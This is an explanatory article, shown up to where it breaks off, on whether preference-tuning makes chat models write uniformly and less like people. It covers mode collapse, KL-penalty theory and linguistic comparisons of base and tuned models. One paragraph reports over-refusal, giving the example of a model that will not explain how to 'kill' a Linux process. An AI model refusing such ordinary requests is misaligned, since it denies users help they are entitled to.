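# Does preference-tuning make language models sound uniform and less human, and do uncensored models reverse it?

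## How chat models are trained, and where the claim came from

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build them in two phases. First, the model learns to continue many kinds of text, mostly from the web, books and code. Then the developer trains it on example answers and on judgements of which answers are better, until it behaves as an assistant. A base model has gone through only the first phase. A tuned model has gone through both, and other writers call it post-trained, aligned or "instruct".

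Since late 2022, many users and some researchers have complained that the second phase of training makes models write in one smooth, cheerful, over-organised voice and give much the same answer each time they are asked a question. They usually blame preference-tuning, the part of the second phase that uses judgements of which answer is better, and especially its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some users add that "uncensored" models, which are open models that somebody has altered or trained to refuse few requests, don't write in this voice. The complaint combines three questions that need separate answers: whether tuning makes output less varied, whether it makes output less like human writing, and which part of training is responsible.

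### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software draws one, and the process repeats. A base model learns these probabilities from an enormous quantity of text, typically 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a course on RLHF. Nothing in that training marks a question as something to answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) shows what the company's base model, GPT-3, did when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It continued with more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. This is a sensible guess about a web page, since the original request could easily appear in a list of exercises. Jan Leike, who then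 led alignment research at OpenAI, gave Axios the same explanation in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

The usual first step towards an assistant is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token, the same way it learned to predict web pages. To turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). For the moon prompt, a contractor would write a couple of sentences that a child could follow. After enough such examples, the model answers the prompt, whereas the base model produced more requests. The examples also contain the contractors' habits of wording, so this stage can already change a model's style.

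Preference-tuning starts from comparisons. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives two replies to the moon prompt, one about people who flew there in a rocket and another that opens by defining the Moon as a natural satellite. Both are correct, but a labeller with a six-year-old in mind would prefer the first. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings like this for 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, a second network that scores replies to predict which ones labellers would choose. In the last step, InstructGPT generated answers to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty discouraged the model from moving far from its starting distribution. The finished InstructGPT answered the moon prompt in one sentence, saying that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent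 them back so that everyone could see.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's in about 85 per cent of comparisons, even though the extra training used, by OpenAI's account, less than 2 per cent of the computing and data that went into the original text prediction. The judgements came from a small group of people. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and they did not claim that it captured broader preferences.

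Later methods still rely on comparisons between replies but collect or use them differently. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Given the rocket and satellite replies, it raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. In AI feedback, a language model chooses between replies, sometimes using a list of written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, so any bias in the judging model can pass into the new one. In rejection sampling, the developer generates many answers, scores them, and fine-tunes the model on the best ones as if a person had written them. The training step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but Lambert classes the whole method as preference-tuning because preference scores determine which answers the model imitates.

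Developers now combine these steps in different ways. Lambert and Timbers describe Meta's recipe for Llama 3 as six rounds of rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The open Tülu 3 recipe uses supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks outputs such as the answer to a mathematics problem, without relying on anyone's preferences. Comparing a base model with the finished chat model therefore measures the combined effect of all the stages. To attribute a difference to one stage, researchers need the models from before and after it.

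In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits supervised fine-tuning with the question-and-answer format and preference-tuning with style. This is an intuition practitioners have from experience, and it fits the popular suspicion that preference-tuning is the source of the uniform voice. But in a lecture, Lambert also describes preference-tuning as making a model "richer and more flexible", which sounds like the opposite of the complaint that it makes models sound the same. Both descriptions can be true, since a model may handle more kinds of request than before and still handle each of them in only one way.

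### Refusing and tone of voice

Supervised fine-tuning and preference-tuning can both teach a model to refuse requests. A developer can include written refusals in the demonstrations used for fine-tuning, and labellers or an AI judge can rank a refusal above a dangerous answer during preference-tuning. Lambert names safety as an early success of RLHF. The lecture lists over-refusal among the results of pushing preference-tuning too hard, and gives the example of a model that will not explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, which only means stopping a program.

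Tone is separate from refusal. Lambert's textbook gives two helpful replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the user that it will be fine, and to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other tells the user that the stress is a normal reaction and that one quick practice run will be enough. The replies differ in warmth, and a refusal could likewise be curt or apologetic. InstructGPT had an assistant's manner but did not refuse reliably. OpenAI warned that training a model to follow instructions might make it easier to misuse, and called reliable refusal an open research problem. Removing the refusals from a tuned model, by whatever method, changes which requests it fulfils, but whether it also changes the model's voice has to be measured.

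### The post that blamed RLHF

The complaint got its name from *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022), which a pseudonymous researcher at the AI-safety company Conjecture published in November 2022. It compared davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a tuned model that OpenAI sold to developers. The term "mode collapse" came from work on earlier image generators. In language models, it means a severe loss of output diversity, in which a model keeps returning to the same few answers.

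janus asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?" many times. Nearly every reply was a version of the statement that there is no one answer to this question, and the model often gave the next token a probability above 99 per cent. The replies from davinci went in all directions. janus then asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 put far more weight on 97. Under other wordings its favourite was usually 97, 33 or 42, at anything from 10 to 70 per cent. It is hard to imagine a labeller who rewards the number 97, and for janus this was the reason to think that tuning had done something more general than teach a few stock answers. The effect did depend on the prompt. When janus dressed the request up as a session with the Python programming language, text-davinci-002 gave a flatter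 spread of numbers than davinci did.

Tuning seems to do more than lower the temperature, the setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. When janus raised it to 1.4, little changed, and at 1.9 the text stayed close to the stock answer until it turned into word salad. Editing the middle of an answer also made little difference. When janus inserted a sentence about people who naively take shadows for substance, the model worked it in and then ended with the same closing sentence as before, word for word.

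The post was first titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", but janus dropped "due to RLHF" within the month. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus reported that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002 at all. OpenAI had mentioned in a footnote, public since January, that the InstructGPT models on sale came from a "similar but slightly different" method. Commenters under the correction supplied the details from OpenAI's index of models. The method, FeedME, was supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. The RLHF model was the next one, text-davinci-003, as Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* also explains. janus admitted to talking with dozens of people for months about behaviour "due to RLHF" without hearing an objection. Others made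 the same mistake. In a 2025 forum dispute, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF*, one participant challenged the others to name anybody who had read OpenAI's announcement correctly before the index came out.

The correction ruled out the explanation but not the observations, and several other explanations fitted them just as well. Imitating a small, highly rated set of answers might narrow a model's output by itself. Text-davinci-002 might also have picked up its narrowness from other models. Leike told one commenter that the rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, and if some of those had gone through RLHF, fine-tuning would have passed on their tendencies. The selection might also matter more than the algorithm, because keeping only answers rated seven is very close to rejection sampling, and so to preference-tuning. Outsiders could not decide between these explanations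 because they did not know what data the model had been trained on. To settle the question, a commenter proposed training several models by different methods on data that everyone can inspect.

janus kept two examples that did involve RLHF. One came second-hand from Paul Christiano, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI. A team there had by accident pushed a model much too far towards a reward for positive sentiment, and whatever story it began, it steered to a wedding party. At least once it broke off, started a new section and told an unrelated story about a wedding. The other was an OpenAI summarising model, also pushed too far, that forced every summary into one template, misspellings included. Both cases establish that optimising against a reward can collapse a model's output. They are accidents or deliberate extremes, though, and tell us little about the milder tuning of a released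 assistant.

In March 2023, researchers at Conjecture published a first retest, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. They gave number prompts to text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 (the RLHF model) and code-davinci-002, which is more likely than davinci to have been the starting point for both tuned models. The RLHF model did not settle on 97. Over four prompts, the base model's probabilities were not consistently more spread out than the tuned models', and only text-davinci-002 showed a collapse. The researchers suggested that the KL penalty in RLHF might keep a model's output close to its original variety, whereas plain fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. They also reran a comic story that text-davinci-002 had kept ending with the narrator's departure. The untuned davinci, at a low temperature, had somebody leave in six of ten attempts, so tuning may have had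 little to do with that ending. The researchers also noted evidence against their thesis in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which showed RLHF making the model's probabilities less reliable and more concentrated.

Four prompts about numbers are weak evidence, and the essayist Gwern, who had used all these models to write poetry, was unconvinced. In the discussion under the retest, Gwern ranked davinci as the most varied, text-davinci-002 next and the RLHF model last. Gwern had tried to write Japanese waka verse with text-davinci-003 and got no usable poems, while its predecessor varied topic and form without trouble. Gwern argued that the retest measured the wrong thing, because a model can have many options at every word and still arrive at the same place, much as a chess grandmaster has several good moves against a weak player and wins with any of them. The wedding-party stories might therefore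 look perfectly varied token by token. Gwern proposed comparing whole answers by meaning instead, but the retest's author had already tried that with an OpenAI tool, which rated similar answers as far apart, and had given up. Gwern's ranking is one experienced user's impression, but the objection to the measurement holds even if the ranking is wrong.

### "ChatGPTese" and the four claims inside it

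As ChatGPT spread, the complaint moved from random numbers to prose. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, an undated summary, Gwern's main complaint is that outputs "start to sound the same", like "ChatGPTese". Gwern defines mode collapse as a loss of creativity or diversity after RLHF or instruction-tuning, which makes supervised fine-tuning a possible cause too. The symptoms include poems that drift into rhyme unasked and a temperature setting that no longer has a useful effect. Models also become worse at imitating a varied population, which matters to social scientists who use them as stand-ins for survey respondents.

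Gwern thinks developers tolerate this because tuning improves the single answer a casual user sees, and the lost variety shows only across a large collection. This makes commercial sense. *Style and information*, Manning's book chapter on RLHF, attributes the very high scores of Llama 3's chat version in a public contest between models to its more entertaining personality. Gwern adds that ChatGPT's text is now all over the web and in other companies' training data, so models without any RLHF of their own pick up its manner. If so, a recent base model is no longer a clean sample of human writing, and comparing it with its tuned version will understate what tuning does. Gwern gives no measurements for these claims and makes a partial exception for the Claude 2 and 3 models, whose prose seemed less objectionable.

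"They all sound the same" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. For example, a model that answered every prompt with the same fine paragraph by a human essayist would be completely uniform but still sound human. The text janus got at a temperature of 1.9 was varied, but it was word salad that no person would write.

One claim is about how much a model's answers to a single prompt vary. For example, a model asked ten times whether bugs are real might explain each time that there is no one answer. Researchers measure this variety by giving a model the same prompt many times and counting how many answers differ in wording or meaning. If they can see the model's probabilities, they can also compute the entropy, which is high when many continuations are likely and low when a few have nearly all the probability.

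Answers can also lack variety across prompts, as when a model ends every story at a wedding, however the user began it. To measure this, researchers take one answer to each of many prompts and check how much the answers share in their openings, sentence patterns, layout and plot. They often use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar content lie close together. Some similarity is harmless, as among recipes, so researchers need to compare the results with a base model's answers or human answers to the same prompts.

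Different models may also resemble each other. For example, chatbots from two rival companies might both respond to a request for a poem about the sea with four rhymed stanzas and a hopeful ending. Researchers can measure this by giving several models the same prompts and checking whether answers from different models are about as similar as repeated answers from the same model. Models that each show little variety can still differ from each other, as when one always picks 97 when asked for a number and another always picks 42.

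The last claim is that chat models write less like people. Asked about sleeping badly, for example, a chatbot might give a title, two bulleted lists and a closing rule of thumb, where a friend would write two sentences. To measure the difference, researchers collect human and model texts of the same kind on the same subjects and compare how often features such as particular words, grammatical constructions or punctuation marks appear in each. They may instead train software to tell the two apart, or ask readers to guess, and they treat the model's texts as more human-like the more often the software or the readers get it wrong. The result depends a good deal on which human texts they choose, because a chatbot's answer about sleep differs far more from messages between friends than from a health magazine.

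## Theory: why training on preferences could narrow a model's output

RLHF has an exact mathematical goal, so we can calculate how a model would spread its probability over the possible answers to one prompt if the training succeeded completely. This is the kind of variety janus tested with random numbers. The calculation is much less informative about whether the answers sound human.

### The goal of RLHF and its solution

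If training only maximised the reward model's score, a language model would do best by always giving the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, because any lower-scoring answer would reduce its average. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even if the reward model measured human preferences perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give an example in which 51 per cent of labellers prefer one answer and 49 per cent prefer the other. An accurate reward model scores the first answer slightly higher, so a model that only maximises the score never gives the second.

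The KL penalty counteracts this. It measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which preference-tuning started. Write p₀(y) for the probability that the reference model gives answer y, p(y) for the probability under the model in training, and r(y) for the reward. RLHF looks for the p that maximises

average reward under p − β × KL(p, p₀)

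Here KL(p, p₀) is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over answers drawn from p. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as p favours answers that are unlikely under the reference model p₀. β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from p₀.

The solution takes a few lines of algebra. Define a distribution q by

q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranged, this gives r(y) = β log(q(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. Put that expression in place of the reward in the objective, and the p₀ terms cancel, which leaves

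β log Z − β × KL(p, q)

The first term does not depend on p. KL(p, q) is never negative and is zero only when p equals q, so q is the optimum. The ideal RLHF model therefore gives each answer its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

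### How a slight preference becomes a large one

When we compare two answers to the same prompt, Z drops out:

q(a)/q(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Most of the theoretical argument about RLHF and variety comes from this formula. If two answers earn equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and they keep their old proportions. A model that told one joke 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent of the time would go on doing so. But a small difference in reward can have a large effect. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability, their rewards differ by 0.2 and β = 0.1, the exponential is exp(2), about 7.4, so the probabilities go from 50–50 to about 88–12.

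A gap of 0.2 is close to a tie. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models usually follow, the odds that a rater prefers a to b are exp(r(a) − r(b)), so 55 per cent of raters would prefer a and 45 per cent would prefer b. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) state the general rule that the optimum raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is typically between 10 and 100. The table applies the rule to two answers that start out equally likely.

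| Raters' split | Favoured answer's share at β = 1 | at β = 0.1 | at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51–49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55–45 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80–20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues apply this to word choice, arguing that even if a rater has no strong preference between two synonyms, the optimal RLHF model will use one of them nearly all the time. The table shows no change when the rater is truly indifferent, and when the preference is very slight, it supports "nearly all the time" only towards the low end of β. Exact indifference is probably rare, though, and a reward model adds small errors, which the exponential magnifies in the same way.

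Some of this sharpening is useful. Raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement may be random error. When it is, following the majority removes mistakes. More is lost when people disagree because their tastes differ, or when several answers are good.

The formula may also help explain why, in janus's post, raising the temperature did not restore variety before the text fell apart. The probabilities in q belong to whole answers, while temperature acts on one token at a time. Raising it gives nonsense a small chance at each token, and the risk accumulates over a long answer. Slocum and colleagues print two short stories about a doctor from a DPO-tuned model, both of which name the doctor Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, one of the two new stories broke down into invented words and scraps of code. The match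 with janus's results is only suggestive, because OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF.

DPO does not use a separate reward model but has the same optimum. Solving the formula for the reward gives β log(q(y)/p₀(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. DPO treats β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) as an implicit reward and adjusts the model until this quantity predicts the raters' choices. The proof by Slocum and colleagues covers both methods, so the table applies to DPO as well. In practice, the two methods can still produce different models. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that DPO's implicit reward is poorly calibrated for answers that are very unlikely under the reference model.

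### Typicality bias

According to the formula, equally good answers keep their old proportions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters upset this balance. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have met before, and that they judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Raters with these tendencies would prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and add it to the reward:

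r(y) = quality(y) + α log p₀(y)

The reference model's probability stands in for familiarity, on the reasoning that a model trained on an enormous amount of text gives typical text a high probability. The weight α measures how much raters care about it. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

q(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Any positive α therefore raises the reference distribution to a power above 1, which makes likely answers likelier and unlikely ones rarer.

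Suppose a model asked for a joke about coffee produces one of three equally funny jokes, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6. Raising the three probabilities to the sixth power gives 0.015625, 0.000729 and 0.000064, which rescale to about 95, 4 and 0.4 per cent. Without the bias, the probabilities would have stayed at 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and computed each answer's probability under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted the α that best predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about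 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

They also ran a simpler check on four preference datasets, counting how often a base model gave the preferred answer the higher probability. The five base models did so about 52 to 62 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. The lowest results, on summaries of forum posts, are barely distinguishable from chance with 2,500 pairs each. One of the four datasets contains GPT-4's judgements, so it is not evidence about human psychology.

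This is fairly good evidence that raters give higher marks to text to which a base model assigns a high probability, but it doesn't establish that they prefer the text because it is familiar. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and if clear answers are also more predictable, part of α reflects a preference for quality rather than familiarity.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The coffee-joke arithmetic illustrates the mechanism well but is a poor guide to its strength, because the fit and the formula use different units. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula needs the total for the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. At β = 0.1 the exponent is then about 1.06 instead of 6.7, and three 100-token answers that started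 at 50, 30 and 20 per cent would end up at about 51, 30 and 19. The bias could still matter where answers differ more in typicality. In the Llama fit, a difference of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied the more typical answer's odds of winning by 1.42. At β = 0.1 the optimum raises that factor to the tenth power, which is about 33.

AI feedback might narrow a model's output further. If tuning makes a model both write more predictably and favour predictable writing, then a tuned model used as a judge will pass on a stronger bias than the human raters had. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* by having two families of small open models judge pairs of very short stories at every stage of their training. When asked which story was better, no tuned judge chose the more predictable one as much as one percentage point more often than its own base model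 did. With only ten writing prompts, the researchers could not rule out a shift of up to about five points on the pairs that differed most, but they found no sign of a strong feedback loop.

### Is KL-regularised training designed to collapse?

Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty preserves or reduces variety. Korbak and colleagues say it preserves the fluency and diversity of the original model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that, with the penalty, every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues conclude the opposite in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025).

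They all use the same optimum and differ mainly in what they count as collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two initially equally likely answers with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting. Training makes the higher-reward answer exp(100), or more than 10^43, times as likely as the other. The other answer keeps a non-zero probability, but in practice the model will never produce it.

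That number depends heavily on β. With the same gap of 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.01 and only 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.1. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so the same β can constrain a model tightly in one project and loosely in another that scores answers on a different scale. The effects of common settings therefore range from a mild preference to complete collapse.

A higher β doesn't always solve the problem either, because it pulls the model back towards the answers that were already most likely under the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example of two good answers that earn rewards of 0.75 and 1, where the lower-scoring answer is almost seven times as likely under the reference model. At the optimum, the two answers are equally likely only at a single value of β, about 0.13. Above that value the lower-scoring answer is more likely, and below it the higher-scoring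 one is. If the rewards are equal, as when a program gives one point for any correct solution to a mathematics problem, no β will make an unusual correct solution as likely as a common one.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. In all but one of the runs with ordinary KL-regularised training, the model ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. This is more narrowing than the formula predicts. The two answers earn equal rewards, so at the optimum they should keep their original proportions. The KL penalty was probably too weak to keep the model near that optimum. For a reference model that split evenly, dropping one number altogether would incur a penalty of 0.007 at β = 0.01, compared with a reward of 1 for a valid answer, so the penalty would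 do little to counter chance fluctuations during training.

Their more realistic test showed some narrowing, but far less than the collapse in the number task. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a reward model, then counted distinct answers to creative questions. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 afterwards, depending on the algorithm, with an uncertainty of about 0.25 on each figure. Diversity of meaning, measured with embeddings, fell by about an eighth, while diversity of wording rose.

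Slocum and colleagues also blame the KL penalty, but for a different reason. The penalty has two parts. One rewards the model for spreading its probability widely, and the other penalises answers that are unlikely under the reference model. Since β multiplies both, a developer who lowers it to allow higher reward also weakens the reward for variety. This is a fair criticism of using one setting to control both parts, but it does not make the penalty the source of the pressure to narrow, because without any penalty the model would collapse completely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, and describes the KL term as an opposing force that developers have to tune carefully.

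### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues want models to represent minority opinions fairly. They argue that a model should give answers in proportion to how often people prefer them, at least on questions without a single correct answer. They show that standard RLHF fails to do this even with a perfect reward model and β set to 1, because the reference model's biases carry over into the trained model.

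Their example is a prompt for a drink suggestion. Suppose that 60 per cent of people prefer the answer "tea" to "coffee", but the reference model suggests coffee nine times out of ten. At β = 1, the optimal tuned model multiplies the reference model's 1 to 9 odds of suggesting tea by the raters' 3 to 2 odds of preferring it, so it suggests tea only 14 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, the raters' odds are first raised to the tenth power, and tea rises to about 87 per cent. Neither result matches the 60 per cent of people who prefer tea. If the reference model practically never suggests tea, the raters' preference makes no difference at β = 1. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse.

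They looked for it by drawing pairs of answers from two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually gave one answer in the pair nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were far more even. They suspect that length is the cause, since every additional token makes an answer less probable. If so, the result is weak evidence about variety, because a model can give two 100-token answers probabilities that differ a millionfold and still produce thousands of different answers.

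Preference collapse is a real property of the optimum, but their proposed fix did not make these models more varied. In its pure form, the fix drops the reference model and rewards the model for spreading its probability. OPT-1.3B then produced unnatural text, with a perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) above 2,300, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. A modified version brings the reference model back in for improbable answers. By the researchers' own measure, it matched the reward model's preferences 29 to 41 per cent better than standard RLHF did, but its output usually had lower entropy. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the best-matching version had an entropy of 0.79, against 1.05 for standard RLHF.

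### From the formula to a real chat model

Developers do not train to the optimum, and they often stop once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), adding an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping there. Xiao and colleagues say OpenAI appears to have stopped early, and they accept that this reduces the bias, although the target stays the same. A figure such as 88–12 therefore shows the direction in which training pushes, but a released model may have gone only part of the way or, like the model in the number task, overshot.

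The formula also treats each prompt separately and assumes that the model can represent any distribution of answers. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a layout that raters liked in one kind of answer can spread to others. This could explain why stories written for different prompts resemble each other, but the derivation doesn't cover it. The derivation also doesn't cover resemblance between rival companies' models, which would require similar raters, similar data or copying.

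The theory also does not predict which style will win, because it takes the rewards as given. Raters who liked curt, sarcastic answers would produce curt, sarcastic models with just as little variety. Typicality bias further predicts that common phrasing will become more common, but it does not specifically predict bulleted lists or a cheerful tone. It does suggest why a model might sound less human. Nik Khah and Bahreini note from earlier research that people do not generally write the text that a language model rates as most probable. A model that keeps to its most probable answers could therefore drift away from human writing even if raters like every one of them.

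Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model even without preference data, because it trains the model to match the distribution of the example answers. If those answers all share one style, the model's output would narrow to that style. More varied answers would, in theory, preserve more variety.

The stories that Nik Khah and Bahreini collected suggest that supervised fine-tuning matters a great deal. For stories from two model families, Zephyr and OLMo-2, they measured how unpredictable the text was, token by token, to the other family's base model. For Zephyr, unpredictability fell by 24.9 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and was 24.0 per cent below the base model's level after DPO. For OLMo-2, the figures were 9.2 and 7.0 per cent. Nearly all of the gain in predictability therefore came before any preference pairs were used, so typicality bias in those pairs cannot account for it.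 The bias could have entered earlier if the example answers used for fine-tuning came from models that had already gone through preference-tuning. DPO did have a separate effect. Relative to the family's own base model, the DPO stories were more predictable to each family's final model than the fine-tuned ones were, even though they were not more predictable to the other family's base model.

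## Comparing the prose of base models, tuned models and people

The theory leaves open whether tuned models write less like people. To find out, linguists count grammatical features in texts by people, base models and tuned models. Several of these studies use a method that the linguist Douglas Biber developed in the 1980s to compare kinds of human speech and writing.

### Biber's dimensions

People write differently in a love letter and a tax form, and linguists call such varieties of language registers. In a 1988 study, Biber compared 21 registers of English, 15 written and 6 spoken, by having a program count 67 features in every text, such as past-tense verbs, contractions, questions and nouns. Biber then used a statistical technique called factor analysis to find groups of features that tend to occur together. As Biber and Egbert (2024) explain in *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal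 Dimensions of Register Variation*, the assumption is that features occur together because they serve related purposes. Biber found six such groups, called them dimensions, and named each after its apparent purpose.

The first dimension runs from "involved" to "informational". Involved language has many contractions, present-tense verbs, verbs of thinking and feeling, and uses of "I" and "you". Informational language has many nouns, long words, prepositions and adjectives placed before nouns. A friend might say about a flat, "I think you'll love it, it's really quiet", while an advertisement for it might read "a quiet residential location with excellent transport links".

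To score a text, researchers calculate how many standard deviations each feature is above or below its average. They add the results for the involved features and subtract those for the informational ones. A text that is one standard deviation above average in contractions and one below average in nouns gets 2 points from those two features. In Biber's data, face-to-face conversations averaged about 35, personal letters about 20, general fiction just under 0 and academic prose about −15.

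With differences this large between registers, a fair test needs human and model texts of the same kind.

### Half a text to finish

In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024; published in PNAS in 2025), Reinhart, Brown and colleagues had six models continue texts written by people. They assembled two collections of 12,000 texts each, covering academic articles, news, fiction, speech, blogs and film or television scripts. They took roughly the first 1,000 words of each text and gave the models the first half, so they could compare each continuation with what the human author wrote next.

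Two of the models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, which OpenAI offers only in tuned form. The other four were base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The base models simply continued the text, while the tuned models were instructed to write exactly 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. The researchers removed every text on which any model had failed, which left 8,290 texts in one collection and 9,615 in the other.

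The table gives some of the rates that Reinhart and colleagues measured in the first collection, as percentages of the human rate.

| Feature | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B, tuned | Llama 3 70B, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | 527% | 261% | 102% |
| Nominalisations | 214% | 151% | 91% |
| Agentless passives | 53% | 89% | 98% |
| "Because" | 20% | 38% | 105% |
| Contractions | 60% | 139% | 129% |
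| Adjectives after a verb ("the horse is big") | 90% | 131% | 154% |

The largest difference is in present participial clauses. GPT-4o used two in one sentence about a wrestler: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The four tuned models used this construction at 2 to 5 times the human rate, while both base models were within 6 per cent of it. The tuned models also used about 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations as people did. These are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" or "robustness". Together, these features make prose dense and heavy with nouns.

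Agentless passives, such as "the model was fitted", leave out who did the action. The two GPT-4o models used them about half as often as people did, but the tuned Llama models were only 4 to 11 per cent below the human rate, so avoiding passives is not common to all tuned models. GPT-4o's low rate also shows that it was not simply writing like an academic, since academics use many passives as well as many nominalisations. The base and tuned Llama models both used more contractions than people did, which suggests that the tendency predates tuning, while GPT-4o used far fewer than people.

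The base models were closer to people overall. Of the 66 features in the full results, the larger Llama base model was nearer to the human rate on about 40, and its tuned version was nearer on a little over 20. The tuned models' largest departures from human rates were also much larger than the base models'. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models had similar profiles.

The base models used most individual features at about the same rates as people but combined them in ways that people don't. Reinhart and colleagues trained a simple classifier, which weighs each feature separately, to tell one model's texts from human ones. Its accuracy was about 75 per cent for the Llama base models, 91 per cent for the tuned Llama models and 96 per cent for the GPT-4o models. A more flexible classifier, which can also use combinations of features, reached 89 to 96 per cent even for the base models.

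Reinhart and colleagues attribute the tuned models' style to human preferences during instruction tuning, whether or not developers intended it. Their evidence supports the claim that tuning causes the style, at least for Llama 3, because the base and tuned versions share the same pretraining. But it does not separate the effect of preferences from that of supervised fine-tuning, which Meta also used.

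### Distance from human style

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) used a similar design with 16 models but measured Biber's dimensions instead of single features. They gave the models the first 500 words of 500 British English texts in many genres and compared the continuations with the rest of each human text. Besides involvement, Biber's dimensions cover narration, persuasion, abstraction, signs of composing on the spot, and how much a text relies on its situation. For example, a speaker who says "over there" instead of "in the shop that closed in March" relies on the situation to show which place is meant.

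Human texts also change style as they go on. In this collection, the later parts were on average 1.5 points more informational than the openings. Milička and colleagues allowed for this by dividing each model's average shift on a dimension by the standard error of the differences between the two parts of the human texts. They then squared the six results, added them up and took the square root to get one distance per model.

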